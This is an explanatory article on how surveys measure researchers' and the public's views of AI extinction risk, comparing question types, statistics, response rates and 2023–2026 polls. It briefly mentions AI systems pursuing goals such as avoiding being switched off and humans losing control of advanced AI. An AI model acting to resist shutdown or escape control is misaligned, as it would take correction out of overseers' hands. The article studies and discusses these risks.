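# Extinction risk from AI: what researchers believe, what the public believes, and why surveys disagree about public concern

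## Two groups and five kinds of survey question

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. Pollsters in the United States have asked about it repeatedly since 2023. In May of that year the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

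Polls give different impressions of how much the public shares researchers' worry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Its article *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, although 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. These results could both be right, because the pollsters asked somewhat different groups different questions. Most of the disagreement about public opinion on this subject starts with such differences.

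### The groups and the risk

AI researchers are people who publish technical research on AI. AI safety specialists, who work on preventing harm from advanced systems, overlap with them but should be considered separately, because many chose the work after concluding that the danger was serious. A survey that mixes the two groups will tend to find more alarm than a survey of AI researchers at large. Employees of AI companies differ from both groups because they have inside knowledge and a stake in the industry.

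The CAIS statement is no substitute for a survey of any of these groups. Its signatories include philosophers, economists and executives as well as AI scientists, and the list doesn't show how many people read the statement and declined to sign. Individual estimates are no better a guide to what experts think, because the answer depends on who counts as an expert. Rethink Priorities (2023), a think tank that polls Americans on AI, cites published estimates ranging from 2%, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, to more than 90%, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI.

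"The public" usually means the adult population of one country, most often the United States. A poll of registered voters covers a smaller group.

Extinction strictly means that everyone dies, but many questions cover more than that. The press release for the CAIS statement cites a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future, and a person could agree with that while picturing mass unemployment or dictatorship. Surveys of specialists often ask about "existential catastrophe", which also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. Questions can also define the cause broadly. In one scenario in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, people deliberately use nuclear or AI-enabled weapons, and the scenario counts as long as the catastrophe would not have happened without AI. Some questions set a deadline of 10 or 50 years,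 and others set none. These differences make figures hard to compare. In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one participant tried to compare the results with estimates from a conference on global catastrophic risks, and noted that the conference attendees had considered only extinction, only by 2100, and only from superintelligent AI.

### Five kinds of question

An open recall question asks people to name dangers without suggesting any. Otto's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) describes one that the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, has used since December 2022 with samples of 300 Americans. It asks respondents to list three events, from most to least probable, that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Respondents count as aware of the risk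 if they mention AI, robots or computers, but not if they write only "technology". The answers show which threats come to mind first, but they are a poor guide to which threats people reject, because someone who gives AI a 10% chance of ending humanity will still leave it off the list if three other dangers seem more likely.

In a ranking question, respondents choose from the pollster's list of threats, typically in answer to wording such as "Which of these is most likely to cause human extinction?" *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) allowed one choice from nuclear war, climate change, an asteroid impact, a pandemic and AI, and an estimated 4% chose AI. The polling company YouGov allowed up to three choices from its own list in 2023 (Rethink Priorities, 2024), which probably helps explain why 17% chose AI there. Both results depend on how people see the other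 threats. If a war made people more afraid of nuclear weapons, the share choosing AI would fall even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

Questions about degree of concern are the most common source of alarming headlines. A typical example is "How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival?", with answers from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all". Elsey and Moss point out that people can take such a question to be about how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Somebody who thinks extinction extremely unlikely could reasonably answer "very concerned" because they think no outcome would be worse.

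Agreement questions ask whether the respondent agrees with a statement. The CAIS statement is the usual example. Rethink Priorities put it to 2,407 US adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, and estimated that 59% of the population agreed and 26% disagreed. Agreement is hard to interpret because the statement combines several claims: that the risk is real, that reducing it should be a priority, and that it belongs alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A respondent can agree while thinking the risk very small. Rethink Priorities also warn that agreement may not mean support for any particular policy.

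Finally, a pollster can ask for a numerical probability: "What is the percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction by the year 2100?" Some surveys accept any number from 0 to 100, while others offer bands. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Topline questionnaire*, from a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, offered seven bands, from "very unlikely" (less than 5%) to "very likely" (more than 95%). The question was about AI harming at least a tenth of the world's population within ten years, which is far short of extinction, and the bands may be precise enough for that. They would be too coarse at the low end for a question about extinction. The researchers coded every answer in the lowest band as 2.5%, so a respondent who meant one in a million would be counted as one in 40 when the answers were averaged.

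Rethink Priorities notes that people who answer in percentages do not necessarily understand what the percentages imply, even though numbers look more exact than words.

### Median, mean and share

Even when everyone answers the same numerical question, the reported result depends on how the analyst condenses the answers. Suppose ten people estimate the chance of extinction from AI, and their answers, in per cent, are:

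0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 30, 90

The median is the midpoint once the answers are in order. Here the fifth and sixth answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, which is 153 divided by 10, or 15.3%. A newspaper could also report the share of people at or above a threshold. Four of the ten gave 10% or more, so 40% see at least a 10% risk.

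All three figures are correct. The mean is three times the median almost entirely because of the person who answered 90%. Without that answer, the mean falls to 7% and the median stays at 5%. The share depends on the exact cut-off, because people tend to give round numbers and the cut-off is often one of them. Changing "at least 10%" to "more than 10%" lowers the share from 40% to 20%.

Real answers have much the same shape. In the June 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, the most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%, while an estimated 13% of the population would have answered exactly zero. Rethink Priorities advise reporters to show the whole distribution for this reason. When only one figure is available, the median usually better represents a typical respondent. However, it hides the minority who think extinction is likely, and for some purposes they are the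 group of most interest.

### Two meanings of apathy

People who call the public apathetic about AI may mean that concern is low, so people say extinction doesn't worry them when asked directly, or that salience is low, so the subject rarely comes to mind unless somebody raises it. Questions about degree of concern test for low concern, and open recall questions test for low salience. People can easily be concerned about AI when asked but rarely bring it up themselves.

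In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely. Nearly all of them (25% of the whole sample) did not put AI among their top two issues, so about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. About 4% ranked AI highly without expecting extinction, presumably because of jobs or some other worry. The salience of AI as a political issue can therefore rise without a rise in the salience of extinction, and vice versa.

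Everyday worry falls between people saying they are concerned about AI when asked and naming it among the top issues. Elsey and Moss asked about it separately in April 2023 and estimated that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. Few researchers ask this kind of question. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, examined 189 studies of public opinion on AI and found that 88% of the questions concerned knowledge or beliefs, while 4% concerned emotions and 7% behaviour.

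### Samples and response rates

The response rate is the share of people invited to a survey who answer it. A low rate distorts the results only when the people who answer hold different opinions from those who do not. This error is called non-response bias.

Imagine that a surveyor invites 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 300 are worried about extinction. If 30% of the worried researchers reply but only 15% of the others do, the surveyor receives 90 worried answers and 105 unworried ones. The response rate is about 20%, and 46% of those who replied are worried, compared with 30% of those invited. If both groups had replied at the same rate, the result would have been right. The surveyor cannot tell from the response rate alone whether the groups replied at different rates, and has to look for other evidence, such as whether those who replied resemble those who did not in seniority, country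 or field.

Most polls of the public use online panels, which recruit members in two ways. For a randomly recruited, or "probability-based", panel, the pollster picks addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population and invites the people there to join. People sign themselves up for an opt-in panel, often after seeing an advertisement that promises payment for taking surveys.

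Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three opt-in samples with three randomly recruited panels, using answers from 29,937 US adults in June and July 2021. Pew checked the answers against official figures for 28 facts on subjects such as voting and health. The randomly recruited panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average, and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Much of the opt-in error seemed to come from "bogus respondents", who mostly answer yes whatever the question. On average, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions. Such respondents distort estimates of rare opinions the most. If 5% of the public holds some belief and 8% of a sample says yes to everything, the poll will put the belief at nearly 13%.

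Randomly recruited panels can still have non-response bias. All three of Pew's overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point. Pew attributes the error to having too many politically engaged people in the panels. Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random recruitment is no longer a useful sign of accuracy. They work for Verasight, which sells both randomly recruited and opt-in surveys. In Pew's figures, the randomly recruited panels were still more accurate on most subjects, but the figures come from 2021 and none of the 28 facts concerned AI.

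Most studies of AI opinion don't use random samples. Dreksler and colleagues found them in only 18% of the studies they could classify, while 43% used online samples with no adjustment. Rethink Priorities' polls fall between these two kinds, because they recruit from Prolific, an opt-in pool, but adjust the results. The June 2023 invitation mentioned only "current attitudes", to avoid attracting people with a special interest in AI. The analysts then estimated how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, and weighted those estimates by each group's share of the US adult population. This corrects for having too many graduates, for example, but not for a trait that nobody measured, such as a strong interest in technology news.

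### The psychology of perceived risk

The question of why dangers alarm people is older than AI. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Participants also rated each one on nine seven-point scales, including whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether skill or care can avert it, whether it is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread "on the level of a gut reaction".

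The nine ratings moved together in two clusters. The researchers called one "dread risk", which covered how catastrophic, fatal and viscerally frightening a risk seemed. The other, "unknown risk", covered how new, involuntary, poorly understood and slow to show its effects a risk seemed. Later work, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), added lack of control to the dread cluster.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in August 2013. People's ranking of the risks had hardly changed in 35 years, but dread now counted for more, and involuntary exposure and lack of control contributed more to dread. Participants gave the least risky item on their list a 10 and scored the rest in proportion. Nuclear power averaged 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure far more people every year. The sample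 was small and far from random, so the exact scores deserve little weight, but the gap between perceived danger and casualty figures is a durable finding.

Extinction caused by AI would be near the extreme of almost all these scales. It would be new, involuntary, fatal to everyone at once and impossible for any individual to avoid. A chatbot that someone chooses to use to draft a letter has few of those qualities. The theory therefore predicts that people will react strongly when a pollster mentions extinction, but feel little when they think of AI as the product they used that morning. The theory can't be used to judge whether the strong reaction is excessive. Researchers can compare people's fears of cars and reactors with a count of deaths, but no such count exists for human extinction.

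## What AI researchers say about extinction

Because there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk of extinction from AI, journalists and campaigners often cite the opinions of AI researchers. Their figures usually come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys in full. The typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause extinction, or something comparably bad, at 5% or 10%. Yet when University College London (UCL) asked thousands of researchers in 2024 what worried them most about AI, only about 3% mentioned existential risk.

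### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts selects people by where they have published, so the sample doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of who is an expert. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Between 12 June and 3 August, 738 of them (17%) replied. For the 2023 survey it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to every author whose address it could find. Between 5 and 24 October, it received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses (15%). AI Impacts offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work, because a small trial had shown that payment raised the response rate. The invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The 2016 survey had a somewhat higher response rate, according to the *FAQ* (2025) that AI Impacts' lead researcher,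 Katja Grace, wrote to answer critics.

Extinction came up in two places. The first was a question about the long run. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then divided 100 percentage points among five possible outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

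The second place was near the end of the survey, where AI Impacts used several versions of a more direct question and chose at random who got which. One version asked what probability respondents put on AI advances in the future "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another was about the same outcome coming from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third, new in 2023, repeated the general version and added "within the next 100 years". These are the 2023 results:

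| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

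Researchers asked about a catastrophe from loss of control gave a median probability of 10%, while a different group asked about a catastrophe from AI in general gave a median of 5%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. But the groups' answers were similar, with 51% of the first group and 47% of the second saying at least 10%. The medians differ more because hardly anyone chose a number between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when more than half of a group says at least 10%. With groups of this size, the four-point gap could be chance.

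*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the general version, well above the median.

None of these questions is about literal extinction alone. AI Impacts acknowledges this and notes that some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, although 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers came to expect such machines sooner but did not become more fearful. Their combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, while the share giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. The mean probability given to such an outcome fell from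 14% to 9%, and the median was 5% in both years, as it was in 2016.

The exact numbers deserve little weight. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting, and other answers in the survey support this caution. AI Impacts asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better than humans, and others when machines would be able to do every job better. The two events are nearly the same, but the forecasts for a 50% chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs. People whose answers shift by decades with the wording are unlikely to have precise views about extinction. The surveys are better evidence that a large share of those who replied do not regard the risk as negligible. Grace gives this as one reason to ask researchers for their guesses, because people had often assumed that nobody who worked in AI was worried.

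AI Impacts has also published its 2024 results, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the figure that caused the most argument is from 2022.

### The claim about "half of AI researchers"

A dramatic summary of the 2022 survey began to spread late that year. Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of the technology industry, wrote on his website that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI. The physicist Max Tegmark made a similar claim in Time magazine. In the New York Times, the historian Yuval Noah Harari attributed a similar claim to more than 700 academics. A popular comparison between AI and an unsafe aircraft also used the 10% figure.

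In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin (2023) traced the claim to the version of the question about inability to control AI. AI Impacts had invited 4,271 people, of whom 738 took the survey and 162 answered that version. Exactly half of the 162 gave 10% or more. Sundin argued that answers from 4% of those invited, all authors from two conferences, could not support a statement about AI researchers in general. He also argued that campaigners had ignored a similar question with a median half as high. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also published a fact-check of the claim.

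The 4% figure is misleading. AI Impacts shows most questions to only a random subset of respondents, so that it can ask more questions without making the survey longer. People who never saw a question did not refuse to answer it, so the relevant figure for judging non-response bias is the 17% who took the survey. Having only 162 answers does make the result less precise. Chance alone could move the share by about 8 percentage points in either direction, so "half" could be anywhere from 42% to 58%.

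Grace's defence is weaker when it comes to people who started the survey but didn't finish. The figures in the FAQ are for 2023, when 95% of respondents reached the end and on average 96% answered each ordinary question they saw. In 2022 only 73% finished, and the direct question about extinction came late. If everyone who left early would have answered less than 10%, the share answering at least 10% would fall from 50% to about 36% of all who started. That is close to the worst case. The 2023 survey suggests that the real effect was much smaller, since it had few dropouts and four times as many answers to the same question, and 51% answered at least 10%.

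The statistic holds up better than Sundin allowed, but the claim summarizes it poorly. It leaves out disempowerment, which was part of the question, and refers to "researchers" rather than "researchers who replied". It also uses the wording that produced the highest share, although the figure in 2023 ranged from 38% to 51% depending on how the question was worded. Harari's "700" is the number who took the survey, not the number who answered the question.

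Sundin also showed that the survey could support an optimistic headline. Of the 559 people who answered the long-run question in 2022, 20% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, while 9% gave an extremely bad outcome the same odds. Campaigners who quote only the 9% figure give a lopsided picture of what researchers expect. But the optimistic result doesn't make the pessimistic one unimportant, since someone can expect AI to go well and still think a 5% chance of catastrophe is far too high.

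### Objections to the questions and the sample

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) collected complaints about the 2023 survey from researchers whom AI Impacts had invited to take it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He thought many of them reflected an "AI-doomer" perspective, and objected that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would one day exist. Only the long-run extinction question includes that assumption. The direct versions let respondents allow for the chance that such machines never arrive, yet they drew more answers of 10% or above, so the assumption can't be what produced the worrying figures.

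Dietterich also doubted that respondents carefully analyze the risk before they answer. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, complained that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Both criticisms are right. An answer of 5% is an informed person's impression, formed in a few minutes, and different respondents may have imagined quite different events. Grace told the magazine that it was still important to find out whether most researchers considered existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should do so.

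Other critics point out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. AI Impacts answers that it has little reason to please any one funder because it can easily find funding for such work, and that it spends much of the money on paying respondents, which reduces bias. The questions and anonymised data are public, so critics can check for slanted wording.

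Dietterich's refusal raises the more serious possibility that sceptical researchers tend to drop the survey when they see what it contains, which would make the remaining answers too pessimistic. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction. Even if all 492 would have given less than 10%, the share giving at least 10% on the general version would fall only from 47% to 40%.

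A much larger group never opened the survey. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate. This is consistent with what Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American after ignoring an invitation, that junior people were probably more likely to reply. But seniority made little difference to the answers. Among respondents with more than 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Researchers in Asia were slightly less likely than average to reply. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a median of 10% on the direct questions,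 compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe, so better coverage of Asia would probably have raised the overall figures.

Comparisons of this kind can't detect whether researchers who worry about AI were more likely to reply than researchers with the same job and citation count who find the subject silly. The best evidence on that point comes from a question about how much thought respondents had previously given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10% said "a great deal". Those who had given it little or very little thought had a median answer of 5% on the direct questions, the same as respondents overall, so committed worriers did not create the headline figure. The result is less informative about dismissive researchers who didn't reply, because they are not in the data.

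Of the researchers who answered, 47% gave at least a 10% chance. If only 30% of all the invited researchers would give an answer that high, they would have to be about twice as likely to reply as everyone else to produce that result. If only 10% would, they would have to be eight times as likely. A twofold difference is conceivable, although AI Impacts found no sign of one, but an eightfold difference is hard to believe when the invitation didn't mention risk.

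Surveys by other groups also suggest that concern is common, though perhaps less common than AI Impacts found. A 2019 survey cited by Grace and colleagues asked NeurIPS and ICML authors the long-run question. The 524 people who took part, out of 2,652 invited, gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, 36% of 327 respondents agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That survey reached only about 5% of its target population.

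### What researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the UCL survey, rejects the AI Impacts approach of asking researchers for probabilities. It argues that this approach treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and reveals little about how uncertain they are or how much they differ. The UCL team instead asked researchers what concerned them.

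The survey team emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from those who had posted papers in four AI categories of the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. This is a wider group than the one AI Impacts surveyed, as it includes scientists who use AI as a tool in other fields and social scientists who study it. Still, three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI. The survey was in English only, ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and offered no payment.

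Grace puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4%, while the UCL paper gives 7.6%, because the two figures count different things. Of those invited, 7.6% started the survey, 5.3% finished it, and 4.3% (4,260 people) both finished it and consented to the use of their answers. The share of invitees who finished was 14% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey and 5% for UCL's. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people with an interest in the subject were probably more likely to take part, and they report no comparison with non-respondents. If the response rate is a reason to dismiss the AI Impacts results, it is a stronger reason to dismiss the UCL results.

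The key question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", was open-ended, and 3,718 people answered it. The team sorted the answers into about 50 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. They placed 3.4% of answers under existential risk, which they defined as fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. More answers fell under malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%), jobs (7.1%) and hype (5.1%).

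The worries varied widely, and the most common category covered only about one answer in nine. The UCL team separately counted four other categories that overlap with what AI Impacts asked about: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to 12%, though the true share must be lower because some answers fell into more than one category. Even at 12%, nearly nine in ten of those who answered were most worried about something else.

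That result is compatible with a median of 5% or 10% in the AI Impacts surveys. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity at some point, and who is certain that people are already using it to fake videos of politicians, may well name misinformation as their greatest worry. If every researcher answered this way, AI Impacts would report a median of 5% and UCL would find nobody who named existential risk.

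Many respondents to the AI Impacts survey do seem to think this way. In 2023 the group asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% answering "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share answering "extreme" concern. The two surveys had consistent results on what researchers find most pressing, but only AI Impacts asked how likely they think extinction is.

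O'Donovan and colleagues go further than their data allow when they present the 3% as a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology rather than a potential superintelligence. In their survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable and 24% disagreed. The team did not define AGI, but the term usually means AI that can match humans at most kinds of intellectual work, which would be far from a normal technology. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were only slightly more likely to be concerned about extinction. About 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable.

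The paper also compares researchers with the British public, using polls from 2023 by the Office for National Statistics and others. The two groups differed mainly in how much good they expected from AI. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, while 36% of the public did not believe it would. The groups were much closer on harms, and both put disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime in their top three when choosing from a list. The public's fourth concern was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less contact between people.

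The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public from one, though UK-based researchers gave similar answers to the rest. It also doesn't cover extinction, because the UCL team didn't ask the public the open question behind the researchers' 3% figure.

### How the answer changes with the sample

AI researchers who know more about AI safety tend to be more worried. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, about 10% of those invited. Most invitations went to NeurIPS authors, and others went to PhD students, LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge where Field carried out the project. Field asked respondents whether they agreed with statements and did not ask them for a probability of extinction.

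Among all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Holding both views is reasonable, but campaigners and sceptics could each cite the same survey to support their case.

Field also tested familiarity with ideas from safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard the term or knew it only by name. Another was "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people could always just turn off an AI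 that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and belief that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample, would produce some correlation by themselves, since they know the vocabulary and presumably chose the work because they were worried. Field also gave respondents a short passage to read, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. A single passage is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that ignorance is the main cause of scepticism. In the AI Impacts data, respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human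 machines gave a median of 9% on the direct questions, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Thinking about the risk may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more.

Leaders in AI safety give much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%. Several distinguished between the two outcomes, and one put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The organisers had invited people who already worked on such dangers, so the results don't represent the views of AI researchers in general.

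People without professional expertise can also give high estimates. Before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, attendees answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, and their median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Choosing to attend an event on the subject seems to predict a high estimate at least as well as professional knowledge does.

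AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, which could also explain some of the gap between these groups and the researchers surveyed that year. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one and 39% a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems). The two questions differ too much to measure a trend, but the 2023 answers may understate how worried researchers are now.

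A survey can also produce alarming figures by setting a low threshold for catastrophe. In late 2025, 272 AI experts took part in a Delphi study, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The panel judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody changed course. But the definition of catastrophe included any event that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, a cost that Hurricane Katrina exceeded in 2005.

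## What people answer when a poll asks about human survival

In September 2026, estimates of extinction risk from AI, which had circulated mainly among specialists and campaigners, became general news. Pollsters for Politico, CBS News, Reuters and Quinnipiac University all questioned Americans about AI that month. Most people took the threat to humanity seriously when a poll named it. In Politico's poll, 63% said the risk was at least moderate, and in Quinnipiac's, 73% said they were concerned. But in six YouGov polls between April 2023 and April 2026, the share concerned about AI ending the human race ranged from 36% to 46%. Most of the difference could come from the questions rather than from a sudden rise in alarm.

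### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned that month and, in a post on X, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed Coxon, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

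Hubinger's estimate of at least a 10% chance of human extinction within 10 years is well above what AI researchers typically say. The median answer in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years. Hubinger is a safety specialist and a company employee, and people in either group may hold different views from AI researchers in general.

Many people took the post for a blunder or a kind of advertising, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Other prominent figures had published similar numbers for years. Axios cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction. But this post reached a larger audience, and millions of people learned that researchers routinely discuss such odds. Some coverage compared this to hearing the same odds from Boeing.

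The public encountered the numbers as individual guesses. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explained "p(doom)", shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and warned that not everyone who uses it means extinction. Its examples ranged from AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to the view of AMI Labs founder Yann LeCun that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". It also quoted Hinton calling all such figures wild guesses. Neither Axios article cited a survey of AI researchers, so readers had little basis for judging which estimates were typical.

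The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, called for slower development, while President Trump dismissed the fears. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September polls therefore measured opinion during or soon after a burst of alarming news.

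### How 63% became the headline

Public First, a research firm in London, questioned 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. It asked how great a risk there was that advanced AI would one day destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the three most worried answers and a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, and Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* gives the rest:

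| Answer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% |
| Moderate risk | 26% |
| Very low risk | 15% |
| No risk | 7% |
| Don't know | 15% |

Politico added the first three rows and reported that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day". That is true, but people who called the risk very low also accept that AI could destroy humanity, and including them raises the total to 78%. An editor who wanted a calmer headline could have used the same answers to report only the 37% who saw a significant risk or worse, or only the 17% who thought the outcome almost certain.

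Other outlets went further and reported a judgement about risk as an emotion. Common Dreams did this in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, as did Landymore (2026) in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Public First had asked about the size of the risk, and a person can call a risk moderate without feeling afraid. YouGov (2026) did ask about feelings. Between 31 March and 2 April, it showed 1,099 adult citizens a list of words and asked which described how they felt about advances in AI. The most common choices were "cautious" (54%) and "concerned" (47%), while 23% chose "scared". The news in September may have frightened more people, but the share who were scared would have had to more than double in five months before a majority was scared, let alone terrified.

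The 26% who saw a moderate risk were the largest group in Politico's poll and are the hardest to interpret, because "moderate" has no agreed number. The Centre for the Governance of AI's 2018 questionnaire labelled anything below 5% "very unlikely", and a respondent who thinks that way might call a 4% chance of extinction very low. Another might think of the stakes and call the same 4% significant. The scale also had no option between "moderate" and "very low", so people who thought the risk was low had to choose one of those or say they didn't know. Those who chose "moderate" were counted in the 63%.

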